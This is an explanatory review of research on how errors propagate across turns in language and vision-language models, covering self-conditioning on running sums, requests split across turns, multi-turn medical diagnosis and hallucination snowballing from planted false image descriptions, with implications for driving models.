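Sinha and colleagues ran the task on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. By the product rule, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. One reason for the gap may be that the first turn is easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number and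 repeat it. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or add pairs of numbers, but had more trouble keeping a running total.

Accuracy per turn also kept falling as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it could be responsible. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They kept the length and format of the history the same and varied only the share of wrong answers.

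Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that context length is one cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This second effect is self-conditioning. The experiment is good evidence that it is causal because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the errors could not have come from a difficult dictionary or an unlucky sequence of words.

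Later work on other kinds of text agrees in part. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the correctness of models' earlier statements in long written answers, and also found separate effects of past errors and of length. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models in 36-turn dialogues, once given their own earlier replies and once given the correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, the correct history did not significantly improve how closely the replies matched the reference wording. Under one overloaded prompt, though, models working from their own replies drifted away from the reference within ten turns and never recovered, while with the correct history their match to the reference stayed steady throughout. The harm from a flawed history therefore seems to depend a good deal on the accompanying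 instructions.

### Size, thinking and two attempted fixes

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were no less affected by their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy dropped when the history contained errors, and the effect was, if anything, larger than in smaller models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, so a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of wrong answers.

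*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points to a similar mechanism in small models that call software tools. After a call failed, the models tended to repeat it, and they were more likely to do so when the context held two or three copies of the failed call. Rewording the error message made almost no difference.

"Thinking" models were the exception. Developers train these models to write out long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many past answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The training may make the models less likely to continue the patterns in their context. The software also deletes the reasoning from past turns, which may let the model approach each turn afresh. In the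 reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

Ordinary chain-of-thought did not have this benefit. When Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step and gave them artificial histories containing flawed reasoning, accuracy still fell as the errors increased. They are cautious about this result because it is hard to write a history in which the reasoning and the wrong answers fit together naturally. This setup is still the closer match to multi-turn chain-of-thought, where earlier answers stay in the context for later turns to use.

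They also tried two fixes for models without thinking. The first was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B lasted longer as the window shrank, as expected if old mistakes were causing the failures. But a running sum suits this method unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of simple steps, explains that isolating steps in this way can be a problem because the model also needs enough nearby context to notice and correct an error.

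The second fix was to ask the model to check its previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, before going on. Gemma3 models with chain-of-thought did better at first, then collapsed sooner because the checking used up their context. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside artificial tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They estimate that something like it was present in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These estimates rest on judgements about which transcripts resemble self-conditioning, and an agent that repeats a mistake may instead be facing the same obstacle again.

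### Step counts in 2025 and since

The best-known numbers from this work are for how many words, or steps, a model can process in a single turn while giving the right sum at least 80% of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 with thinking reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. By the product rule, 80% success over 2,176 steps would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. These counts are weak evidence about self-conditioning across turns, since each test has only one turn.

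More recent studies use other tasks, so their counts are not directly comparable. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b calculate a text's MD5, a standard digital fingerprint. This takes 196 dependent tool calls, and the model has to carry four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. With one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 runs produced none because they stopped early, looped or were abandoned during development.

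Pai and Xian present this as evidence that the limit implied by p^n is not fundamental. However, the success rate is consistent with the product rule. A rate of 21 in 34 over 196 steps corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per step, so the model may just have been very accurate. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence against the rule. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64-round calculation, which would be very unlikely if errors occurred independently and at the same rate at every step. Once a run had passed a wrong number to a tool call, the error stayed in the calculation.

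Their other main finding was that gpt-oss-120b's success rate collapsed when they deleted its reasoning from earlier turns. Putting the same words back in a different part of the context did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 steps. This complicates the advice to remove old text from the context. Deleting past reasoning may have protected the Qwen3 thinking models from their own errors, but gpt-oss-120b needed its past reasoning to keep track of the calculation.

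Newer models still perform worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate 3D worlds. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and one version of Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's performance declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Longer simulations may also be harder in other ways, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole decline.

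### Which part of the task fails?

Very different failures can produce the same fall in success rate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separated them with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model receives a record with a short code and two numbers. It has to add the numbers, increase a counter by one and report whether the code has appeared before. Serval scored these components separately and kept the model's own answers in its context throughout.

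In 20 runs without thinking, Qwen3-8B never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, and its errors in handling the current record rose slightly at most. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model was no worse in the second half at recognising a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it struggled with codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which by design could only come up later in a run, and it began to mistake new codes for old ones as the number of codes it had seen grew.

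Serval also found the same rise when it looked only at runs with no earlier errors of any kind. Self-conditioning can't explain the rise in those runs, though this check is based on only eight errors. At least in this task, the later steps were inherently harder, which neither the product rule nor self-conditioning takes into account.

A follow-up experiment shows propagation clearly. At around step 100, Serval changed the counter in the model's own previous answer to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by ten when he checked 16 to 20 steps later. The error didn't grow, because the model kept adding one at each step as instructed. Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues use, those later updates would count as correct. When he placed the true value before every new message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps,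 but this requires an outside source for the true value.

### From clean text to foggy images

These experiments make amplification plausible for driving models. They show that errors in the context can cause more errors even when the input is intact, and that a larger model is not necessarily safer.

The size of the effect is hard to extrapolate to images. Sinha and colleagues measured it after 100 turns of the same question, with a history that could be full of wrong answers in the same format. A driving dialogue has three or four turns, each asking for something different. A false "Critical objects: none" gives the model no pattern of bad waypoints to imitate, so any harm probably comes from its content, as it did with the altered counter.

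The two settings also differ in what a model can use to recover. In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the words remain legible, so a model that ignores its past answers still has the information it needs to compute the right total. In fog, the evidence is damaged too. A thinking model might ignore its earlier description, look at the frames again and miss the car for the same reason as before. It would then be wrong at every turn even without self-conditioning. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes a related criticism of the text experiments. Those experiments inject errors into a history with no environment behind it, so they can't separate the effect of a false record from the effect of a bad situation that the record describes.

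The text results are closest to the RoboDriveBench corruptions that damage the prompt. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, somewhat like cabin talk in a driving prompt. The counter, which had been perfect, then failed in all 20 runs, while the model's handling of the current record hardly changed. If driving models behave the same way, irrelevant text may damage what they carry over from earlier turns more than their reading of the current input. However, Serval's result comes from one small model without thinking, and its counter is much simpler than a description of a road.

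## Do models recover from an early misinterpretation in a dialogue?

When Serval inserted a false counter value in his bookkeeping task, the model kept counting from it unless he supplied the true value. Ordinary dialogues often include corrections too, such as when a user adds a detail or a laboratory result comes back. A model that guessed wrong at the start then has the information it needs to change its answer. Researchers have tested whether models change their answers in text dialogues about programming, arithmetic and medicine.

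Most of these tests use incomplete input, which is accurate but lacks information that usually arrives later. Corrupted input contains something altered or misleading, and the correction may never come. A foggy camera image can be both incomplete and misleading. It leaves out the car ahead, much as a vague request leaves out a requirement, but it can also look like a view of an empty road. In the rebuilt DriveVLM, the later turns don't provide a better image.

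### One request, revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split requests that models could usually handle in one message across several messages. One request asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate. Together, the messages contain everything in the original and nothing false, so this tests incomplete input.

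GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn, it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it. The model under test can answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, but nobody tells it that more details will follow. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The model may therefore get several attempts, an advantage over the single-message version, which allows only one. In a manual check, mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of conversations.

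The 600 requests cover six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each request ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces. The average relative loss was 39%, so the models kept about 61% of their score on the complete request. The paper also describes the drop as 25 percentage points, from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of 28%. Only the 39% figure matches the detailed results.

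As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the requests did little harm. They also ran two models on a version in which the user restates all the pieces in one last message at the end of the split conversation. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

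| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The last row is the paper's best evidence that the earlier conversation itself does harm. The final message contains everything the model needs, as the list in the second row does, but the model also has the earlier turns in its context, including its own replies. It scores 18 points lower than with the list alone in one case and 14 points lower in the other, which is roughly half of the total loss from splitting the request. The comparison does not show how much of the harm comes from wrong answers in those turns and how much from the extra text.

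The number of turns seems to matter less than expected. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 requests into two to eight pieces, the two GPT-4o models did much worse with as few as two. A three-turn driving dialogue is therefore long enough for this kind of problem to occur.

### Lost aptitude or lost reliability?

Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts, using the scores S from the ten runs of each request:

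aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the request arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same request averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly keep their ability to solve the problem but become much less consistent.

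These definitions exaggerate the contrast on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. A model that solves a request in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the request in only six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability jumps to 100. Separating aptitude from unreliability does show that the request alone rarely determines whether a model fails, since the same model, with the same pieces to work from, may succeed in one conversation and fail in the next.

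Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words did not make split conversations reliable. For GPT-4o, the lowest setting cut unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in split conversations it stayed at around 30 points, even with the simulated user on the lowest setting too. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a one-token difference in an early reply can send the rest of the conversation in another direction. This would be propagation in a broad sense, though the early difference need not be an error.

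### The early guess

Their main explanation is that a model guesses the details missing from a request, offers a full solution too soon, and then builds on that solution when the real details arrive. Unlike self-conditioning, this process carries a specific false assumption into later answers.

The timing of the first attempt fits this explanation. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns. It rose to 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4 in the next three fifths and 64.4 in the last. The last figure may be inflated. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if Laban and Hayashi measured progress against the conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt would fall into the last group. That can't explain the rise across the first four groups. However, the experiment didn't set when the first attempt occurred,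 so some of the rise may reflect differences between the requests.

Final answers in split conversations also appear to retain material from the model's earlier attempts. They were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete requests, depending on the task. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for those from complete requests.

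Models' neglect of the middle of the conversation may also contribute. In the summarising task, the user supplies new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. A model can miss a requirement this way without having guessed wrong.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. The thinking models in the running-sum experiments, by contrast, ignored their earlier wrong totals. In a running sum, it is always clear which numbers came from the user, whereas a split request requires the model to separate the user's requirements from its own assumptions. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, which leaves more room for assumptions.

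Splitting a task did no harm when the model could finish each part separately. Laban and Hayashi had the GPT-4o models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and the quality scores stayed about the same. A driving dialogue falls between translation and a split request. The model can describe the scene without knowing the next question, but the plan depends on everything before it.

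### Later models, and details that are wrong at first

A test from July 2026 comes closer to corrupted input. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built dialogues in which the user reveals a detail late, gives a wrong detail and later corrects it, or moves on to a related task. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York and then change the location to Brooklyn, for example. The last turn always leads to the same request as in the single-message version, so the original answer key still applies. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

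| | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.5 recovers well from a detail that the user later replaces. Its score falls by two to four points on three of the tasks and rises by four on software repair, a gain of only two problems on a 50-problem test. In the search task, details given late did much more harm than details that were changed. However, the model received an explicit correction each time, which it would not get with fog or a passenger's remark that nobody takes back.

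Changes of task did the most harm in maths and database queries. All nine models in the study lost between 16% and 23% of their maths score when all six changes occurred. A driving dialogue also changes the question at every turn, but the questions are written in advance, so the model does not have to work out which earlier details still apply.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the original requests in September 2026. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks from Laban and Hayashi's collection. Average accuracy fell 36.3 points, from 91.7% when the task was given in a single message to 55.4% when the same task was split across several turns. This relative drop of about 40% is close to the 2025 figure, although the mix of tasks and models is different.

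Code was the exception, with GPT-5.6-Luna falling only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 98% to 95%. Both stayed at 85% or above in every version of the dialogue. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational coding may have helped. The improvement has not carried over to database queries and tool calls, where the same two models scored between 31% and 49% in the multi-turn versions, compared with at least 86% when they received the original task in one message. Neither this study nor the one by Tack and colleagues includes the GPT-6 models.

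Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy when a false detail enters the conversation and the user rejects it. In one problem, a chef buys four bags of onions. The user suggests changing this to two bags, then either withdraws the suggestion or confirms it. A comparison version has two questions about the bags that change nothing. Relative to the undisturbed dialogue, average accuracy fell by 8.1 points after a rejected change, 5.6 after an accepted one and 4.4 after the neutral questions.

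Some of the errors can be traced to a detail the user had rejected. In a problem about two people's earnings, the user proposed raising one person's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then said that the revision did not work. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and gave the wrong total. Across ten models, the rejected detail appeared in 60% of the responses with new errors after a rejected change. The automatic check counted any mention, including one in an explanation, so the share of errors that came from using the rejected detail may be lower.

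Repeating the process made the damage worse. In a test of four models, four rejected proposals cut accuracy by 20.8 points, while four rounds of neutral questions cut it by 8.1 points. Both versions add eight user messages, so the number of turns can't explain the larger drop. The difference suggests that false content in the context lowers accuracy beyond the effect of a longer conversation, even after the user has rejected it.

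But this harm can also occur without a chain of answers. When Chen and colleagues put the original task, the proposal and the rejection into one message, so that the model had no earlier replies of its own to build on, average accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. In the driving results under prompt corruption, a passenger's remark about a speed limit plays much the same role as the rejected number. A model that goes wrong after such a remark may have used it directly, with no error accumulating from turn to turn.

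### Is the model misreading the user?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the models can still reason well but fail to infer what the user wants. On this account, guessing early is a sensible way to help with an incomplete request. The model goes wrong when the user adds another fragment without correcting the guess, because it interprets the lack of correction as approval.

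They separate understanding from execution with a standard rule of probability:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, I is a possible intention of the user and R is the response. P(I | C) is the chance that the model reads the conversation as expressing intention I, and P(R | I) is the chance that it gives response R once it has settled on that intention. If a model understands 60% of problems and solves 95% of those, it succeeds about 57% of the time, assuming it never solves a misunderstood problem by luck. Better reasoning could add at most three of the missing 43 percentage points.

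Liu and colleagues added a second model, a "mediator", that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the tested model to answer. The mediator follows general rules drawn from a few earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on complete requests and 48.5% on requests split across turns, and the mediator raised the latter score to 72.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking improved from 60.8% to 81.9%. A memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem.

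The result is ambiguous because the tested model no longer sees its own earlier replies. The gain could come from a clearer statement of what the user wants or from the removal of the model's wrong guesses. In one of their printed rules, Liu and colleagues instruct the mediator to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's responses. The same rule would make sense if Laban and Hayashi were right that models rely on their own guesses.

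Liu and colleagues claim that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation leaves out information about the user's intention. The design of the test seems to contradict this. By the last turn, the user has given all the information, and the models do well when given the same information in a list. The mediator recovers more than half of the lost performance using only the conversation and some general rules, so the conversation must contain much of the information.

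Other results do support the view that understanding the user is a large part of the difficulty. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn in maths dialogues. When the user gave two details late or changed two details, the model stated the request correctly 98% and 96% of the time, respectively, and its final accuracy was about 97% in both cases. When the user changed the task twice, it stated the request correctly only 82% of the time, and its final accuracy fell to 87%.

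In Chen and colleagues' database results, five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, scored either 42% or 43% in the basic multi-turn version (45 or 46 of the 107 questions). All five had scored above 92% with a single message. Their multi-turn scores would probably vary more if the failures came from each model's own reasoning. The similar scores suggest that something in the dialogues misleads most models, though the scoring method could also explain them.

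Both explanations probably hold to some extent. GPT-5.5 scored 80% on database queries when given a single message, but 65% after the task changed. When Tack and colleagues restated the correct request at every turn, its accuracy after task changes rose to 75%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

The difference matters for driving because the software uses the same questions every time, whereas a user's wishes may emerge bit by bit. These dialogues should largely avoid the problem if ambiguous requests are its only cause, but they remain at risk if models also rely too heavily on their earlier answers. A fixed question can even increase that risk if its wording assumes that the previous answer was right. For example, "How will these objects affect the vehicle?" implies that the list of objects is complete, and the software can't detect when it isn't.

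### Early diagnoses

In medicine, a wrong first answer can do harm even if the model later corrects it, because someone may already have acted on it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tested 11 models on 1,035 written cases, splitting each case into pieces such as the patient's background, symptoms and laboratory results. The input is again incomplete, but every piece is true. Presenting all the pieces in one message changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

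In one version, the model sees the diagnostic question and the answer options at the start. It is told to wait until it has enough information, and it can change its answer later. In the other version, the same evidence arrives in the same order but the question comes last. The table gives results for 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column is the share of cases that changed from wrong to right, divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

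| | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 80% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 56% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 3% |
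| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 15% |

The stronger general models recover almost completely. GPT-5-mini's first answer is wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, but its final accuracy is within one percentage point of its accuracy when it sees the whole case at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects a smaller share of its mistakes, mainly because it makes fewer of them, and about half of those mistakes are probably in cases it would get wrong anyway.

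The smallest models hardly recover. MedGemma-1.5-4B corrects 3% of its wrong first answers. Qwen2.5-3B changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so it is less accurate after seeing all the evidence than it was at first. Both do much better when the question comes last, which means that they can use the evidence if they have not already committed to an answer. The accuracy figures need some caution because they leave out cases where a model gave no answer, which Qwen2.5-3B did 27% of the time with the question first. Size is not the only factor. Med42-v2-70B, a large model trained for medicine, answered 99.9% of the time when it had seen only the question and the options and had no information about the patient.

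Recovery looks much better here than with split programming and maths requests. One likely reason is that the model picks its answer from a short list, so it can switch options without reworking a program or a long argument. The model also has the question from the start, so there is little doubt about what the user wants. By contrast, a driving model's scene description is a longer text containing several claims, and the model must use that text to answer the next question rather than choose again.

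Fang and colleagues also tested what prompts a model to answer too early by moving laboratory results to different points in a ten-turn dialogue with GPT-5-mini. The model gave its first answer on the turn the results arrived in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5, and 8.3% when it was turn 10. Fang and colleagues report 249 cases for this experiment, but all the published percentages look like fractions of 36 cases, so they may be less precise than they seem. The experiment used only genuine laboratory results, but a false result that looked equally decisive might also draw an early answer.

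### Planted errors in clinical reasoning

In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (September 2026), Zhu, Tang and colleagues do use corrupted reasoning. They had a model write short chains of clinical reasoning, then damaged the chains in seven ways. They inserted steps from another question, replaced existing steps with steps from another question, shuffled the steps, deleted important ones, multiplied numbers by a factor between 2 and 10, or added wrong steps before or after a correct chain. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then graded the result.

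Inserting steps from another question, or replacing steps with them, lowered the overall score by 27% to 51%, while altering numbers or deleting steps lowered it by 4% to 7%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "reorganization" harms a reasoning chain more than individual factual errors do. But these figures don't show that reordering steps does more damage than a false fact, because shuffling a chain's own steps was a separate test.

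The score is also a poor guide to clinical harm. Coherence has the largest positive weight, at 30%, while agreement with the correct answer has only 10%. A chain remains coherent even if a dose in it is multiplied by ten. Zhu and colleagues found that 12.4% of their chains were coherent but wrong. These chains had an average score of 0.942 out of 1, although their agreement with the correct answer averaged only 0.371. In a separate check, three specialists in geriatric medicine generally preferred the chains with higher scores, so the score captures something that doctors value, even though it does not reliably separate right from wrong.

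The grading model may also have missed some of the altered numbers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested how well models distinguish faulty clinical records from correct ones. The difference in their judgements was 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for wrongly reported clinical values, even when they could see every step. A small drop in score after someone changes a number may therefore mean that the grader missed the change.

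More importantly for error accumulation, no model had to continue reasoning from the damaged chains. Placing wrong steps before a correct chain gave a score of 0.540, and placing them after it gave 0.477. These scores do not show that early errors are less harmful, because Zhu and colleagues added the wrong steps to chains that already existed, so an early error could not influence the steps after it.

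They also report that quality holds steady for the first four steps and falls sharply beyond the sixth, and they suggest that long chains may accumulate errors. A simpler possibility is that many of the longest chains were long because the researchers had added faulty steps to them. The instructions asked for two to five steps, and three of the seven kinds of damage add more. This explanation applies only if the analysis included the damaged chains.

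An example in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) comes closer to showing how an error spreads. A model explains the damage to insulin-producing cells in a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. At step 2, it makes an unsupported causal claim. The next steps look reasonable, and the first obvious mistake appears at step 5, where the model refers to beta cells that produce furosemide, a drug that makes the body pass more water. One error-finding method identified step 5 as the source. The paper's own method, which rewrites suspicious steps and checks whether the rest of the reasoning becomes consistent, traced the problem to step 2. This is a single chosen case, but it shows why counting the visible mistakes at each step can place the start of an error too late.

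## Why can earlier text outweigh the image?

In a dialogue about an image, the information that could correct an early mistake is usually available from the start, whereas in most of the text dialogues described so far it arrived late. A model that calls a cat a dog in the first turn still has the picture of the cat in its context at the fifth, but models often follow the earlier text anyway. Researchers explain this either by the growing length of the text or by what the text claims, and the two explanations have different consequences for a system that reasons in steps.

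### Image and text in one context

In a VLM's context, an image takes up hundreds or thousands of tokens alongside the words. To produce a new token, the model takes a weighted average of information from everything earlier in the sequence, an operation called attention. The model does this many times in parallel, and each time the weight on token i is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_i is a score for how relevant token i is at that moment, and the sum runs over all the tokens available. The weights always add up to one, so the image and the text compete for a fixed total.

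The number of image tokens stays the same while the conversation grows. If all tokens have equal scores, 1,000 image tokens get two-thirds of the attention when there are 500 text tokens, but only one-fifth when there are 4,000. To restore the two-thirds share, each image token would need eight times the weight of a text token. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can give a relevant patch of the image a very high one. Still, *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) says that early visual evidence becomes harder to reuse because of this growing context.

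Earlier text can also outweigh the image because of its content. If the question is what colour a boy's trousers are, and the history already mentions "a boy in red trousers", the model can copy "red" from the text rather than find the trousers in the image and name their colour. If this explanation is right, a long but irrelevant history should do little harm, and a true description should help.

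### A false description in the history

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested both accounts with a two-turn design called MMHalSnowball. They took 4,973 questions about everyday photographs and had ChatGPT write a detailed description of each picture with a false detail that contradicted the right answer. They put this description into the conversation as the model's own first reply, then asked the question. For comparison, they asked the same question with no history, after a true description, and after an exchange that had nothing to do with the picture's content. These are the accuracies of two open models:

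| History before the question | LLaVA-1.5 7B | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Irrelevant exchange | 65.4% | 74.7% |
| True description | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| False description | 15.0% | 2.6% |

A true description raises accuracy by 18 points, while a false one of similar length lowers it by more than 50. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the text's content rather than its length, at least in a conversation this short. Only the history changed between the conditions, which is evidence that the false text causes the models' wrong answers.

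OpenAI's GPT-4V held up much better, with its score falling from 60% to 52%. That drop may understate the harm, because GPT-4V refused to answer about 12% of the questions when it had no history, which lowered its starting score. On questions it had answered correctly without the history, it switched to the planted answer 23% of the time, compared with 78% for LLaVA-1.5.

The tested models had not written the false descriptions themselves, so the main experiment measures how readily a model accepts a planted error. Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller check using errors that models had made themselves. They asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and a third model to describe images, then asked about false statements they found in the replies. On questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly, more than 59% of the answers repeated the false statement. This is the simplest form of hallucination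 snowballing, but two turns are too few to show whether an error grows.

### Six turns and a false premise

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the conversation to six turns in *MM-Snowball*. Their benchmark has 4,992 dialogues about unedited images, and they used 2,000 of these dialogues for testing. A language model broke down each image's content into small facts about objects, their attributes and their relations. It then changed some of these facts to create a false version of the scene, for example by replacing a cheetah with a leopard.

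The first question is about something basic, such as which animal is in the picture, and the second is about finer details or positions. At turn three, the simulated user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why an animal that isn't in the picture is running. The model should reject the premise. At turn four, the user refers to the false element with a word like "it", and at turn five, the user asks the model to draw a conclusion from that element. At turn six, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

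GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, by comparing them with reference answers. Its grades correlated closely with those of three human experts (above 0.85). These are the accuracies for four of the 11 models:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
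| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 33.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results look most like snowballing. It rejects the false premise about half the time at turn three, but is right in only one dialogue in nine by turn five. Five other models follow much the same path. LLaVA-1.5 accepts the premise almost every time, so its accuracy can barely fall at the next two turns. GPT-5 does slightly better at turns four and five than at turn three, and Kimi K2.5 is as accurate at turn five as at turn one, despite a large dip at turn two. Snowballing is common but not universal, and early accuracy doesn't predict it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 differ by only three points at each of the first two turns.

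Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model answered turns three, four and five all correctly. Kimi K2.5 did so in 37% of dialogues. If its errors at the three turns were independent, the figure would be about 24% (0.613 × 0.595 × 0.652), so the errors cluster in the same dialogues. This could be because accepting the premise once makes a model accept it again, or because some images are harder than others.

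### What the recovery at turn six can show

Nearly every model improves sharply at the last turn, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gains 64 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text had suppressed the visual evidence without erasing it, and built a correction method, CAVR, on that idea. They seem right that the evidence was not erased, because a model that could no longer use the image would have had great difficulty answering three-quarters of the final questions correctly.

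The size of the recovery is harder to interpret, because the question changes at each turn. Nine of the 11 models score higher at turn six than they did at turn one, before anyone had misled them, so the last question may just be easier. A model could also infer from the instruction to look again that something was wrong, and drop the false premise without using the image much. It could even take the right answer from its reply at turn one.

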